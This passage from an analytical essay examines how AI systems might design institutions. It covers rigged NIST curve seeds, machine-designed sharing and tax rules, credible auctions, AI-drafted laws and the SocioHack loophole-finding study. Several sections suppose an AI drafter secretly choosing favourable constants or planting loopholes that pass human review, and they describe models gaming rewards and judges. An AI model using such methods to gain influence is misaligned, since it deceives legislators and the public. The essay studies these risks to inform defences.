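Cryptographers often demand "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers," constants from a source that the designer could not have tuned, such as the digits of pi. The NSA seemed to meet a version of this demand when it supplied elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. As the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains, the standard described them as generated "verifiably at random." Part of each curve came from hashing an arbitrary starting number, called a seed. The hash function prevented the NSA from picking a curve and working backward to a seed. Anyone could check that a seed produced its curve, but the NSA did not explain where it got the seeds.

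Felten noted that if the NSA knew that one in a million apparently good curves had a secret weakness, it could have tried about a million seeds and submitted one that led to a weak curve. He had no evidence that the NSA knew of any weak curves, but the published procedure could not rule out such a search.

More generally, suppose each acceptable option favors the designer with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance that none of *N* options does so is (1 − *e*)^*N*, so a designer with a free choice can find a favorable one with probability

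1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

If each option has a 0.1% chance of being favorable (*e* = 0.001), a designer with 100 options has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one favorable option. With 1,000 options the chance is 63%, and with 3,000 it is 95%. Every option passes review on its merits, and the designer's advantage comes entirely from choosing among them. Researchers have shown that supposedly verifiable procedures for generating constants can leave designers this freedom to choose.

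The best safeguard is to take the choice of constants away from the designer. Felten recommended that NIST generate new seeds in a public random process. If the designer can't influence the draw, the chance of a favorable result falls back to *e*, however many options there are. He also wanted NIST to favor designs in which no choice of constants could create a trapdoor, much as Zuckerman's prescribed graphs limit what a bank can gain by arranging its loans. For Dual_EC_DRBG, an extra step at the end of the process would have achieved this.

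### Where the seeds came from

The origin of the curve seeds went unexplained for more than 25 years. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier on Security, 2023) retells a story that the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas made them from a phrase like "Give Jerry a raise" and then forgot the wording. Valsorda and others offered $12,288 for the answer, tripled if the winner gave it to charity.

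In October 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude found a different answer in less than half an hour. *Claude разгадал 25-летнюю загадку АНБ и обнаружил источник секретных чисел* (2026) reports that five seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator in an old programming library that had been initialized with clock times from 1997 and 1998. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate Claude checked. Valsorda reproduced the result, according to ynet's *תעלומה בת 25 שנה נפתרה בחצי שעה*.

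This makes a planted weakness much less likely. If one curve in a million were weak and the NSA had chosen freely among 1,842 candidates, it would have had only a 0.2% chance of finding a weak one. But nobody has explained why the NSA's program skipped some suitable candidates. The NSA could also have tried many starting times, so it may have had more candidates to choose from.

Even if Solinas chose the seeds honestly, he could have produced a curve with a weakness that nobody knew about in 1997, so reviewers who establish that a designer meant well still have to check the design. In early December 2026 the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries made with AI posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Two days later, Google said that from mid-March its Chrome browser would show a full-page warning on sites whose security certificates use P-256, and Mozilla said it was moving away from such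 certificates too. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that the NSA had not said which algorithms were at risk, and quotes a cryptographer who saw no sign of a practical break.

### The numbers in a constitution

An AI drafting a constitution would have to choose between acceptable options. A term of office might be four years or five, and an amendment might need 60% of the votes or two thirds. Ten choices with two acceptable options each give 1,024 possible constitutions. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of favoring the AI in the long run, the AI has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. Reviewers could ask it to justify each choice and get ten good answers. But a reason why five years is acceptable doesn't explain why the AI preferred it to four.

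The AI gains from this freedom only if it can recognize a favorable version. If it could recognize only half of the favorable versions, its chance would fall to about 40%. If reviewers could forecast the effects equally well, they could identify and reject the same versions.

Legislators could let the AI propose the ranges and then draw lots for the exact values, which would cut the chance of a favorable version from 64% to 0.1%. The lottery fails if the AI has rigged the list, because a feature shared by every version survives any draw. Chile's two-seat rule, for example, would have survived a random choice among the country's maps. Some numbers also have to fit together. A rule that seven judges must agree may work well on a court of nine, but on a court of seven it gives every judge a veto. Such combinations need expert design, as the DES tables did, and legislators would have to test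 the effects of the AI's choices before relying on them.

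## Tax and sharing rules designed by machine learning

Reviewers who doubt their own forecasts could test a proposed rule on volunteers or in simulation before adopting it. AI researchers have done both with machine-designed rules. Of the two best-known early systems, both from 2022, one divided a shared fund and the other set income taxes.

### A sharing rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI to design a sharing rule that people would vote for (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). Four volunteers played each game online for real money. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player put some coins into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund then grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

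The AI's rule competed with three familiar ones. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. A libertarian rule returns each player's contribution plus 60%. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the other three players each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund then grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

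| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player gets back less than they put in. If rich players respond by contributing less, the group has less to share.

The researchers used about 4,000 sets of pilot data to train neural networks that imitated human players. These virtual players also voted, using a formula based on how people had voted in the pilots. The researchers then trained the AI designer on the virtual players through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to raise a score, in this case the votes its rule could expect against a rival rule. New volunteers then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to play again. Their games supplied data for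 training better virtual players, and the process could be repeated.

The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 62.4% of the votes against human referees, who were 61 former players with about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they received.

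Koster and colleagues could explain the rule because they had deliberately given the designer no memory. Payments depended only on the current round's contributions, so a two-dimensional chart could show the whole rule. It was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. The volunteers never saw the chart and had to learn the rule from experience, yet they rated it more transparent and predictable than equal division, a much simpler rule. This suggests that people's feeling of understanding a rule is weak evidence that they understand it.

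### What the votes measured

In the pilots, the best predictor of a player's vote was how much each rule had paid them relative to their starting coins. The vote was a reasonable measure of who had done well over ten rounds, but it provided little information about later rounds.

Suppose an AI manages the fund and raises its payouts by 10%, but takes a fee that starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each round. After ten rounds, the players have received about 4% more than they would have without the AI. If they vote based on their earnings so far, they will approve the arrangement. But they fall behind overall in round 18, and by round 50 the AI is taking half the fund. Anyone who read the fee clause could predict this, but DeepMind's volunteers had no written rules to check.

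Approval is also weaker evidence when the designer was trained on it, just as passing an emissions test is weaker evidence when the carmaker knew the test in advance. Koster and colleagues raise a different concern, that a designer trained on majority votes could favor the majority at a minority's expense.

### An opaque rule and its simple copy

In a later DeepMind project, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues had four players share a pool of up to 200 units. In each round, a manager gave units to the players, who decided how many to return, and the returned units grew by 40%. If players returned too little, the pool ran out. The researchers gave their AI manager a memory, which the earlier designer lacked, and trained it to maximize the players' total earnings instead of their votes. Players earned about 150% more under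 the AI manager than under the best of three simple rules.

The AI's rule was hard to explain, so the researchers studied its behavior and wrote a simple imitation. The imitation mixed equal sharing with sharing in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round. It gave equal sharing a weight of (*R*/200)^22, where *R* is the size of the pool. The weight was about 10% at 180 units, 32% at 190 and 100% when the pool was full. Human players earned about as much under the imitation as under the AI's rule. Players earned more under a retrained AI than under the imitation, but less equally.

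Players clearly preferred the copy to the retrained AI and found it fairer and easier to understand. The comparison was uneven, though, because the researchers had explained to players how the copy worked but said only that the AI manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

Legislators could use the same method and adopt a readable copy of an AI's proposal instead of the proposal itself. The copy would lose any hidden advantage that depended on unnoticed details, but keep any that came from the main features. Legislators could also test how much worse the copy performs than the original.

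The evidence about long-run effects came mostly from simulation. The virtual players kept the pool going for an average of 271 rounds under the AI's rule and 105 under the proportional one, but the games with human players in that experiment ended after 40. Another group of volunteers earned more under the retrained AI in the third of three consecutive games than in the first. This is mildly reassuring, but three short games can't show what happens once people have organized their lives around a rule.

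### Tax schedules from a simulated economy

Salesforce's system had to rely even more on simulation. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues built a small simulated world in which four or ten artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Some workers earn more per house than others. At the start of each of ten tax years, an AI planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the workers share the revenue equally.

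The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement learning. Training them together is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. The researchers therefore introduced the penalty for working first and taxes later, starting with nearly random tax rates. The workers learned to respond to many different tax schedules before the planner began to improve its own.

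The researchers compared the planner with an economy without taxes, a simplified US federal schedule, and rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a one-step economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner set nearly the same rates as the formula. In the larger world with four workers, it beat the Saez rates by 8% on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes, and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

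In the four-worker world, the planner put its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest rates on the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the economies were too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules. However, repeated training runs in the same setting produced similar schedules. The median distance between two schedules was 0.15 when they came from the same setting and 0.57 when they came from different settings.

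That consistency lets reviewers check a proposed schedule without needing an explanation of it. They could rerun the training with the stated goal and compare the results, which should reveal whether someone altered the schedule afterward. Reruns wouldn't reveal a bias in the simulation, because every run would share it. The 2021 preprint of *The AI Economist* warned that people might manipulate future versions to increase inequality and "hide this action behind the results of an AI system."

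### Who builds the simulated people

DeepMind's first project directly tested how much the simulated people matter. Koster and colleagues trained a second designer in the same way, but on simulated players that rationally maximized their own earnings instead of imitating humans. In unequal games, this designer gave most of the money to the three poorer players. When real people played under its rule, the rich players soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players suffered too. Overall, 57.2% of volunteers preferred the rule designed with imitations of people.

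Tax formulas are just as sensitive. The Saez formula sets the tax rate at a given income to

(1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *ae*).

Here *e* is the elasticity, which measures how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes, *a* describes how quickly high incomes become rarer, and *G* is the value the planner puts on extra money for people above that income. If *a* is 2 and *G* is 0, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 36%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 14%. In the AI Economist's simulated world, a standard statistical estimate of the elasticity was about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare when the researchers assumed about 3, largely because the workers affected each other's incomes.

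A designer could use this uncertainty to hide a preference for high earners. In the formula, raising *G* from 0 to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.87, either change lowers the rate from 36% to 22%. A designer that valued high earners more could therefore leave *G* at 0 and claim a higher elasticity. Reviewers would need good evidence about the elasticity to dispute this. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimal tax rates range from about 20% to 80% depending on what economists assume about the elasticity.

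Newer systems use language models in place of purpose-built players. *TaxAgent* (2025), a tax planner built on a language model, improved equality with little loss of productivity in its simulation. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one small model to play both the tax planner and up to 100 workers, each with a written biography. The planner's tax schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US federal one, and adjusting that schedule with a further search increased the gain to 114%.

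These workers lose utility if they are dissatisfied with their taxes, and this penalty halves a worker's utility if the planner gets one bracket wrong. In one example, an entrepreneur is satisfied partly because they keep at least 65% of the next dollar they earn. Whoever writes the biographies and sets the penalty therefore influences whom the planner taxes. When three of these workers elected their own planner, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

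*Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that, in simulations with language models, changing only the rules altered the results about as much as large differences between model families did. A reviewer could therefore mistake a quirk of one model for an effect of the rules. Running the simulation with several unrelated models would help, but they could all be wrong about people in the same way.

Simulations also omit some of the ways people respond to rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's advantage depends on workers having no responses beyond those it models. Its simulated workers can't hide income, emigrate or lobby the planner. A simulation can't show officials becoming dependent on an AI if it gives them no way to do so. Making simulated people imitate real ones only partly solves this, because the data show how people behaved under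 earlier rules. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that such imitations can miss sudden shifts in group behavior, such as the rapid spread of telephones once enough people had one.

### Rules that participants can check

Some rules protect participants without anyone having to predict behavior. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever the others do. The standard example is a sealed second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at 10 should bid 10. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price they pay if they win, but it might lose them the painting at a price they would have accepted. A higher bid would change the result only if it won them the painting for more than 10.

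In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li defined a stricter standard. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, at the point where honesty and a lie first lead to different choices, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of the lie. An ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder remains, meets this standard. If the price is 8 and the painting is worth 10 to you, leaving gains you nothing, while staying can't lose you anything as long as you leave at 10. The sealed auction doesn't meet the standard, because an honest bid of 10 might win nothing, while a bid of 9 might win at a price of 1. Bidding 10 is still the best strategy, because it would also have won at a price of 1, but seeing this takes an extra step of reasoning.

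Neither standard constrains the auctioneer, so Mohammad Akbarpour and Li defined another property, credibility, in 2020. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) explains that an auction is credible if the auctioneer can't profit from breaking its rules in ways that no individual bidder could detect.

If the two bids in a sealed second-price auction are 10 and 7, the winner should pay 7. But the seller can read both bids, invent a third bid of 9.9 and charge the winner that amount. The seller earns 2.9 more, and the winner sees only a price below their own bid, as in an honest auction.

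In an ascending auction, the rival leaves at 7. The seller can pretend that someone else is still bidding, but must choose when to stop without knowing the remaining bidder's limit. If each bidder's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, the remaining bidder's limit is now equally likely to be anything from 7 to 12. If the seller runs the price up to 9.9, the bidder has a 42% chance of staying in, so the seller earns about 4.2 on average. Stopping at 8 earns 6.4 on average, and selling honestly at 7 earns 7.

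This protection depends on the seller's ignorance. A seller that could predict the limit of 10 could fake bids up to 9.9 and lose nothing. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) models a seller with more ordinary private information. Of three standard auctions that are credible in Akbarpour and Li's model, only the ascending auction remains credible in this one. If a far better forecaster ran the auction, bidders would need a way to confirm that their rivals were real.

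Akbarpour and Li also proved that no revenue-maximizing auction can be strategy-proof, credible and finished in a single round of sealed bids. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) avoids this limit by adding a second round. Bidders first lock in their bids in encrypted form and then reveal them, so a seller has to commit to any fake bid before seeing the real ones. The method doesn't protect bidders from a seller that can guess their bids.

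### What a proof covers

Software can check the proofs behind claims like these. *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (Lange, Caminati and colleagues, 2013) tested four such programs on the classic theorem about second-price auctions. AI has since made machine-checkable proofs easier to write. *EconCSLib* (2026) is a library of AI-assisted proofs in economics, written in the proof language Lean. Its version of one auction paper has 7,582 lines of code, but only 39 definitions and statements for people to review.

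Those 39 items matter because a proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people intended. An AI judge found that 31 statements matched the paper and eight didn't, and the project recorded those eight as conditional results. No person had yet approved the comparison. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) warns that mistakes can also enter later, when someone turns a proved design into a working auction.

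Participants might prefer to check the rule directly. This can be extremely hard for arbitrary rules, and sometimes no computer program can do it. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, therefore looked for a limited class of rules that a program could check quickly. Their test case was choosing where along a road to build a public facility, such as a library, when everyone wants it close to home.

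Suppose a town is building a library for three residents who live at kilometers 0, 4 and 11. If the town builds at the average of their reported addresses, the library goes at kilometer 5. The resident at 11 can claim to live at 23 and pull it to kilometer 9. If the town uses the median, the library goes at kilometer 4, and the same lie doesn't move it.

Brânzei and Procaccia wrote each rule as a decision tree, a series of comparisons between reported addresses that ends in a location. For every pair of endings, their program checks whether a resident could gain by lying about their address to change the outcome from one to the other. The program's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and the number of residents.

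The program would also approve a rule that always builds the library at the mayor's reported address. Nobody can gain by lying under that rule, so it is strategy-proof. A second-price auction that pays 30% of the price to the AI that designed it is also strategy-proof, because the fee doesn't change what anyone should bid. A proof covers only the property stated, so neither of these proofs would show who benefits.

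Reviewers can ask for proof of more relevant properties. The tennis club's members could demand proof that they can replace the whole committee within three years, whatever the committee does. The founder's constitution would fail this test, and software could find the reason without predicting how anyone would vote. Proving that an AI won't gain influence over twenty years would be much harder, because the proof would be only as good as its model of how people will behave.

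### The price of simple rules

Requiring rules to be easy to check can make them perform much worse in a large town. Brânzei and Procaccia proved that if a deterministic tree is small enough to check quickly, the total distance from *n* residents to the library is, in the worst case, about *n*/log *n* times the minimum. With 1,000 residents, that is roughly 145 times, ignoring constant factors. Small trees that use randomness, for example by taking the median of a random sample of residents, can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum.

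Auctions involve similar trade-offs. Online advertising exchanges have milliseconds to sell each space, which leaves little time for an ascending auction. Major exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions partly because advertisers wanted more transparency. The winner pays their own bid, so the seller can't raise the price by inventing a rival bid, but bidders have to guess how far to bid below what the space is worth to them.

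Reviewers can also limit what a designer can propose. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) observes that automated design searches only within the kinds of rules and the model of participants that someone supplies. Salesforce's planner could only set rates for fixed tax brackets, so it could not have given itself a role in the tax authority, however capable it became. Legislators could restrict an AI in the same way, much as a regulator could prescribe the graph for a bank's loan pools. They would give up any benefits that less familiar kinds of rules might have brought, and they couldn't measure that loss without letting the AI search for such rules.

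## Laws drafted with AI and loopholes found by AI

Salesforce's planner could only fill in tax rates, but several governments now let AI write the first draft of a whole bill. They rely mostly on the same review that human-written bills get.

### Who reviewed the drafts

The first enacted law known to come from an AI was a 2023 ordinance on water meters in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* reports that it passed unanimously, and *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) adds that the council members didn't know ChatGPT had written it. AI drafting has since become common. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* cites an analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature. LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* reports that AI helped write nearly 10% of the motions in Sweden's parliament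 in 2025–26. Such studies look for AI's writing style, so they can't show whether AI polished the sentences or chose the policy.

Alberta was more open about using AI to draft a law. Its Whisky Act, which defines what distillers may sell as "Alberta Whisky," took effect on 21 May 2026 (Fasken, 2026). The province chose whisky as a low-risk test. *Using AI to Draft Legislation*, which the provincial minister Glubish wrote before the bill was introduced, describes a plan for AI to study whisky laws from around the world and write a first draft. Legislative drafters would then check every clause, government lawyers would look for errors and unintended consequences, and the bill would go through caucus, cabinet and public debate. The published bill (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2025) had only 19 sections and covered a subject the reviewers could easily understand.

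Kazakhstan's first AI-drafted bill, announced in November 2026, is more ambitious, with more than 120 amendments on children's safety online. Parliament used a legal model connected to a database of over 800,000 legal acts. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* reports that deputies reviewed and refined all the AI's proposals with help from outside lawyers and security experts, and the government will review the bill next. The platform is still in pilot testing. According to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*, it is also meant to look for conflicts of interest and model the effects of proposed laws, though specialists keep the final say. If one system does all these jobs, it could miss the same problems when checking a bill that it missed when drafting it.

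The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that a new office would use AI to suggest regular updates to the law and speed up legislation by up to 70%. Schneier on Security points out that the country doesn't directly elect its legislators, and that the AI would give its hereditary rulers new ways to enact the policies they prefer. Voters would have little say in reviewing the AI's drafts.

In the United States, agencies are using AI mainly to write and cut regulations. The Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to help draft rules. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a policy scholar who warns that judges can strike down a rule if an agency skips the required procedures. In Congress, the House clerk's office began using AI in 2024 to work out how bills would change existing law. Staff and members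 normally vet early drafts, but in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* (McQue), Vermont legislator Monique Priestley says policy staff worry that lobbyists could have AI write an amendment and hand it straight to a committee without a legislative lawyer reading it. She knew of no case of this happening. Priestley also worries that AI companies could subtly shape the drafts of laws that regulate them.

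Apart from Kazakhstan's planned modeling, most of the review in these accounts consists of people reading the text. An accident in Estonia shows how much readers can miss.

### The missing words in Estonia

In December 2025, Estonia's parliament meant to cut the tax on online gambling from 6% to 5.5%. The clause it passed covered only "skill games", not games of chance, so online casinos owed no tax from the start of 2026. Holod's *Случайная ошибка привела к отмене налога в стране ЕС* (2026) reports that finance ministry lawyers, parliamentary committee staff and the president all read the text without noticing the omission.

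In ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, Tanel Tein, a leading lawmaker on the bill, says that a ministry comment introduced the mistaken wording in September, a correction removed it in November, and it returned in the version for the second reading. The finance minister blamed parliament and said the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval.

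An online gambling operator's legal adviser spotted the error first, according to Assodigitale's *Estonia scopre un vuoto fiscale sui casinò online*, which summarizes a WIRED report. After the news broke, Luukas Ilves, a former government chief information officer, gave the old law and the amendment to Claude and Gemini and asked whether they contained inconsistencies. *From Slip-Up to Solution* recounts that both found the problem immediately. Ilves already knew there was an error, so this was easier than checking every bill before a vote. He then built a tool that checked every bill, and it rated 102 of 112 as high risk. If most of those bills were sound, lawmakers could learn very little from the rating.

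Parliament corrected the wording in February, and the tax was due to return on 1 March (Focus Gaming News, *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*). The finance ministry put the lost revenue at about €4 million. Casinos voluntarily gave back €500,000 (ERR News, *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error*).

This was about the easiest kind of bad clause to catch, because it contradicted what every lawmaker said the bill was for, and a reader could see that without forecasting anything. The casinos' lawyers also wrote to the committee about it. A designer that planted a clause for its own benefit would not alert the committee, and would make the clause fit the bill's stated purpose.

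### Microlegislation

The political scientist Amy McKay uses the term "microlegislation" for small provisions that serve a narrow interest. Schneier on Security describes them as loopholes that people may not notice until they feel the effects. Lobbyists already write such provisions, and Sanders and Schneier expect AI to make this cheaper because it can work out detailed rules for far more special cases than a human drafter could.

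Suppose a bill lets government agencies buy economic forecasts only from systems with five years of continuous public service. A transitional clause 200 pages later waives the requirement for contracts signed in the first year, since otherwise nobody would qualify. Each clause seems reasonable by itself, and the bill names no company, but together the clauses mean that from the sixth year on, only the suppliers hired in the first year can sell forecasts to the government.

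A reviewer who spent three minutes on each clause could read a thousand clauses in 50 hours. But a thousand clauses form 499,500 pairs, and checking those at three minutes each would take about 25,000 hours. Software can check pairs much faster than people can, but only if someone can specify what makes a pair harmful. Reviewers can avoid defining harm in advance by letting an AI try to profit from the rules and observing what it does.

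### An AI rewarded for beating the rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations, such as those on insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets, whose loopholes regulators or companies later closed. The researchers removed these fixes and kept them hidden as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move the planted loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

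The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model. In each round, it received the regulation, the scoring rules and any patches added so far, and wrote six plans for earning a high score, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a hidden list, estimated the results using hidden rules and added up the points.

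A plan that violated a patch earned no reward. Any other plan earned between 0 and 1 according to its rank in that round, plus 1 if it beat the best score so far or 0.5 if it didn't. Reinforcement learning then made the kinds of plan that earned more reward more likely. Whenever a plan successfully exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch and added it to the rules for the next round. Ten rounds produced 60 plans for each rule system.

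In the airline system, the traveler earned points for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model's plan was to buy a ticket to a more distant city and get off at the connection, which can cost less than flying to the connecting city directly. The plan included carrying only hand luggage, because checked bags go on to the final stop, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings so the airline wouldn't spot the pattern. This one plan matched nine of the ten historical patches.

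Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with three methods that each also produced 60 plans, but without changing the model. The first wrote all 60 at once, the second kept prompting the model with the growing list of patches, and the third combined old plans into new ones. Recall is the share of historical patches for which a method found the loophole. Precision is the share of a method's strategies that matched one of those patches.

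| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Combining plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |

The untrained model found more than half of the loopholes by writing 60 plans, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. The trained model also did not lead in recall on the planted loopholes. It found about 52% of them in both the realistic and the invented worlds, while writing all the plans at once found 61% in the invented ones. The invented worlds are still useful evidence because the model could have read about the historical loopholes during its original training, but not about a loophole in a made-up guild.

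About 12.8% of the trained model's distinct strategies in the historical systems matched no known patch, compared with roughly 11% for the two other methods measured. In the planted and invented systems, the shares were 34.2% and 32.6%. Liu and colleagues treat these strategies as new loopholes but count them as misses when calculating precision. An unmatched strategy may be a real discovery or a plan that wouldn't work. The AI judge rated the feasibility of the trained model's strategies, on a scale from 1 to 4, at 2.8 in the historical systems and 1.9 in the invented worlds. Lawyers would have to check the unmatched strategies before anyone counted them as loopholes.

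The researchers also used Gemini to judge whether a strategy matched a historical patch, and they compared its judgments with people's. Two annotators labeled 100 pairs of strategies and patches. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini's judgments matched the final labels on 93. The researchers also checked how Gemini had translated plans into actions. The annotators judged the translation reasonable in 89.8% of their labels, or 85.9% when plans for which Gemini recorded no action are excluded.

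The trained model might also have learned to write plans that Gemini scores highly instead of finding real gaps. To test this, the researchers showed the original model 441 pairs of plans and asked which one in each pair would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, and mostly picked whichever plan came first. This is somewhat reassuring, but training can teach a model to write plans that a judge scores highly even if the model can't predict the judge's choices when asked.

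The model often refused when the researchers asked it outright to hack a system, but almost never when they presented the same system as a scoring task. When they asked it to review its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. A drafter's assurance that its text contains no loopholes is therefore weak evidence, even if the drafter isn't lying.

### Why the patches never ran out

Liu and colleagues also ran five of the historical systems for 100 rounds instead of ten. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes, 219 in total. In the last round, the accumulated patches blocked every plan for four of the five systems. The researchers still found no stable end point, because some later plans reused earlier tricks in language that sounded more compliant.

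Many of the patches banned the visible form of an exploit without removing its cause. For example, an airline could forbid passengers to book a connecting flight they intend to skip. Passengers could then book the same ticket and say they had changed their minds at the airport. They would have a reason to look for such excuses as long as the whole trip cost less than the first leg alone. Pricing the first leg no higher than the whole trip would remove that reason. When the researchers multiplied the penalties by up to 20, the first successful loophole came later, but the number the model eventually found hardly changed.

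The drug-patent system shows roughly how long this process takes in real life. The model's first patch matched a reform Congress passed in 2003, and later patches matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision and proposals Congress had still not enacted in 2026. The simulation covered this in 100 rounds. The model may have known some of this history, but a company looking for the next loophole would know it too.

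All of these results come from a simulation run by a language model. The simulation can't show how much money a loophole would make or how soon a regulator would notice. However, four other small models also found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes. Stronger models would probably find more, since the main model was far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

The bigger limitation for judging AI-written institutions is that the model searched for gaps in rules somebody else had written. Liu and colleagues didn't ask it to write rules that would work in its favor, or test whether reviewers would notice such rules. Finding gaps and planting them require overlapping skills, since both depend on seeing how clauses interact. But to keep power for decades, a planner would also have to forecast politics and economics, and SocioHack used its own fixed rules to determine what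 happened next.

### Who gains from better loophole-finding

Liu and colleagues suggest that legislators use these tools too, by running them on a bill before it takes effect. Legislators choose when to publish a bill, so they could test it privately for months with the best model available. They can also reduce the opportunity for loopholes by requiring permission for an activity instead of listing what is forbidden.

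Private parties have different advantages. They can act without a vote and keep their plans secret, and one good loophole may be enough. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, based partly on how fast the chips could exchange data. Within weeks, Nvidia offered a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit. The government took about a year to rewrite the rule.

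Private parties looking for loopholes have a large advantage over legislators because they need to find only one gap. Suppose a bill has ten gaps and a test has a 61% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The test will find about six on average, but it will find all ten less than 1% of the time. Even with a 95% chance of finding each gap, it would miss at least one 40% of the time. But private parties still have to find the gaps that remain, and if they use the same model as the legislators, they will tend to find ones that the legislators have already closed. Legislators therefore have the best chance with a new and important bill, which they can test first with a model at least as good as anyone else's, and a much worse chance with the enormous body of older law that nobody has tested in this way.

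Lawmakers can also write standards instead of rules. A speed limit of 50 kilometers per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive safely is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that they differ mainly in when officials work out what the law requires. With a rule they do it in advance, and with a standard a court does it afterward. Rules are therefore better suited to things that happen often, and standards to unusual cases. A standard is harder to evade, because staying just under a limit is no defense. SocioHack patched exploits one at a time and didn't test how well a court applying a broad standard would do.

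AI could make standards more expensive to use. If thousands of companies can each produce a plausible new argument at little cost, courts will have to consider them one by one while the companies continue the disputed conduct. People who want to obey the law will also find it harder to know what it requires.

Most of the legislators' advantages shrink if the drafter is the party that benefits. The drafter can write a loophole instead of searching for one. It can also run the reviewers' test on its own drafts and submit one that passes, as a mapmaker could. The legislators' months of preparation then give it more time to improve the loophole, unless they spend those months on tests that it can't predict.

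Reviewers could still adapt SocioHack by giving the simulated player the drafter's role. They would award it points for contracts, appointments and vetoes, and see how much power it could gain under the proposed law. This test might well reveal the two clauses about forecasting contracts. It would be less useful if the drafter's advantage depended on an economic change that the simulation left out. The simulated player might sometimes gain power just by doing its job, so reviewers should look at its score as well as its strategies.

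### Repairing a law by its purpose

Courts can sometimes rescue a badly worded law by considering its purpose. The US Affordable Care Act offered subsidies for health insurance bought on an exchange "established by the State." Read literally, the phrase excluded people in the many states that used the federal exchange. Sanders and Schneier write that the four words put health services for more than 7 million Americans at risk. In 2015 the Supreme Court read the phrase in light of the rest of the act and allowed the subsidies.

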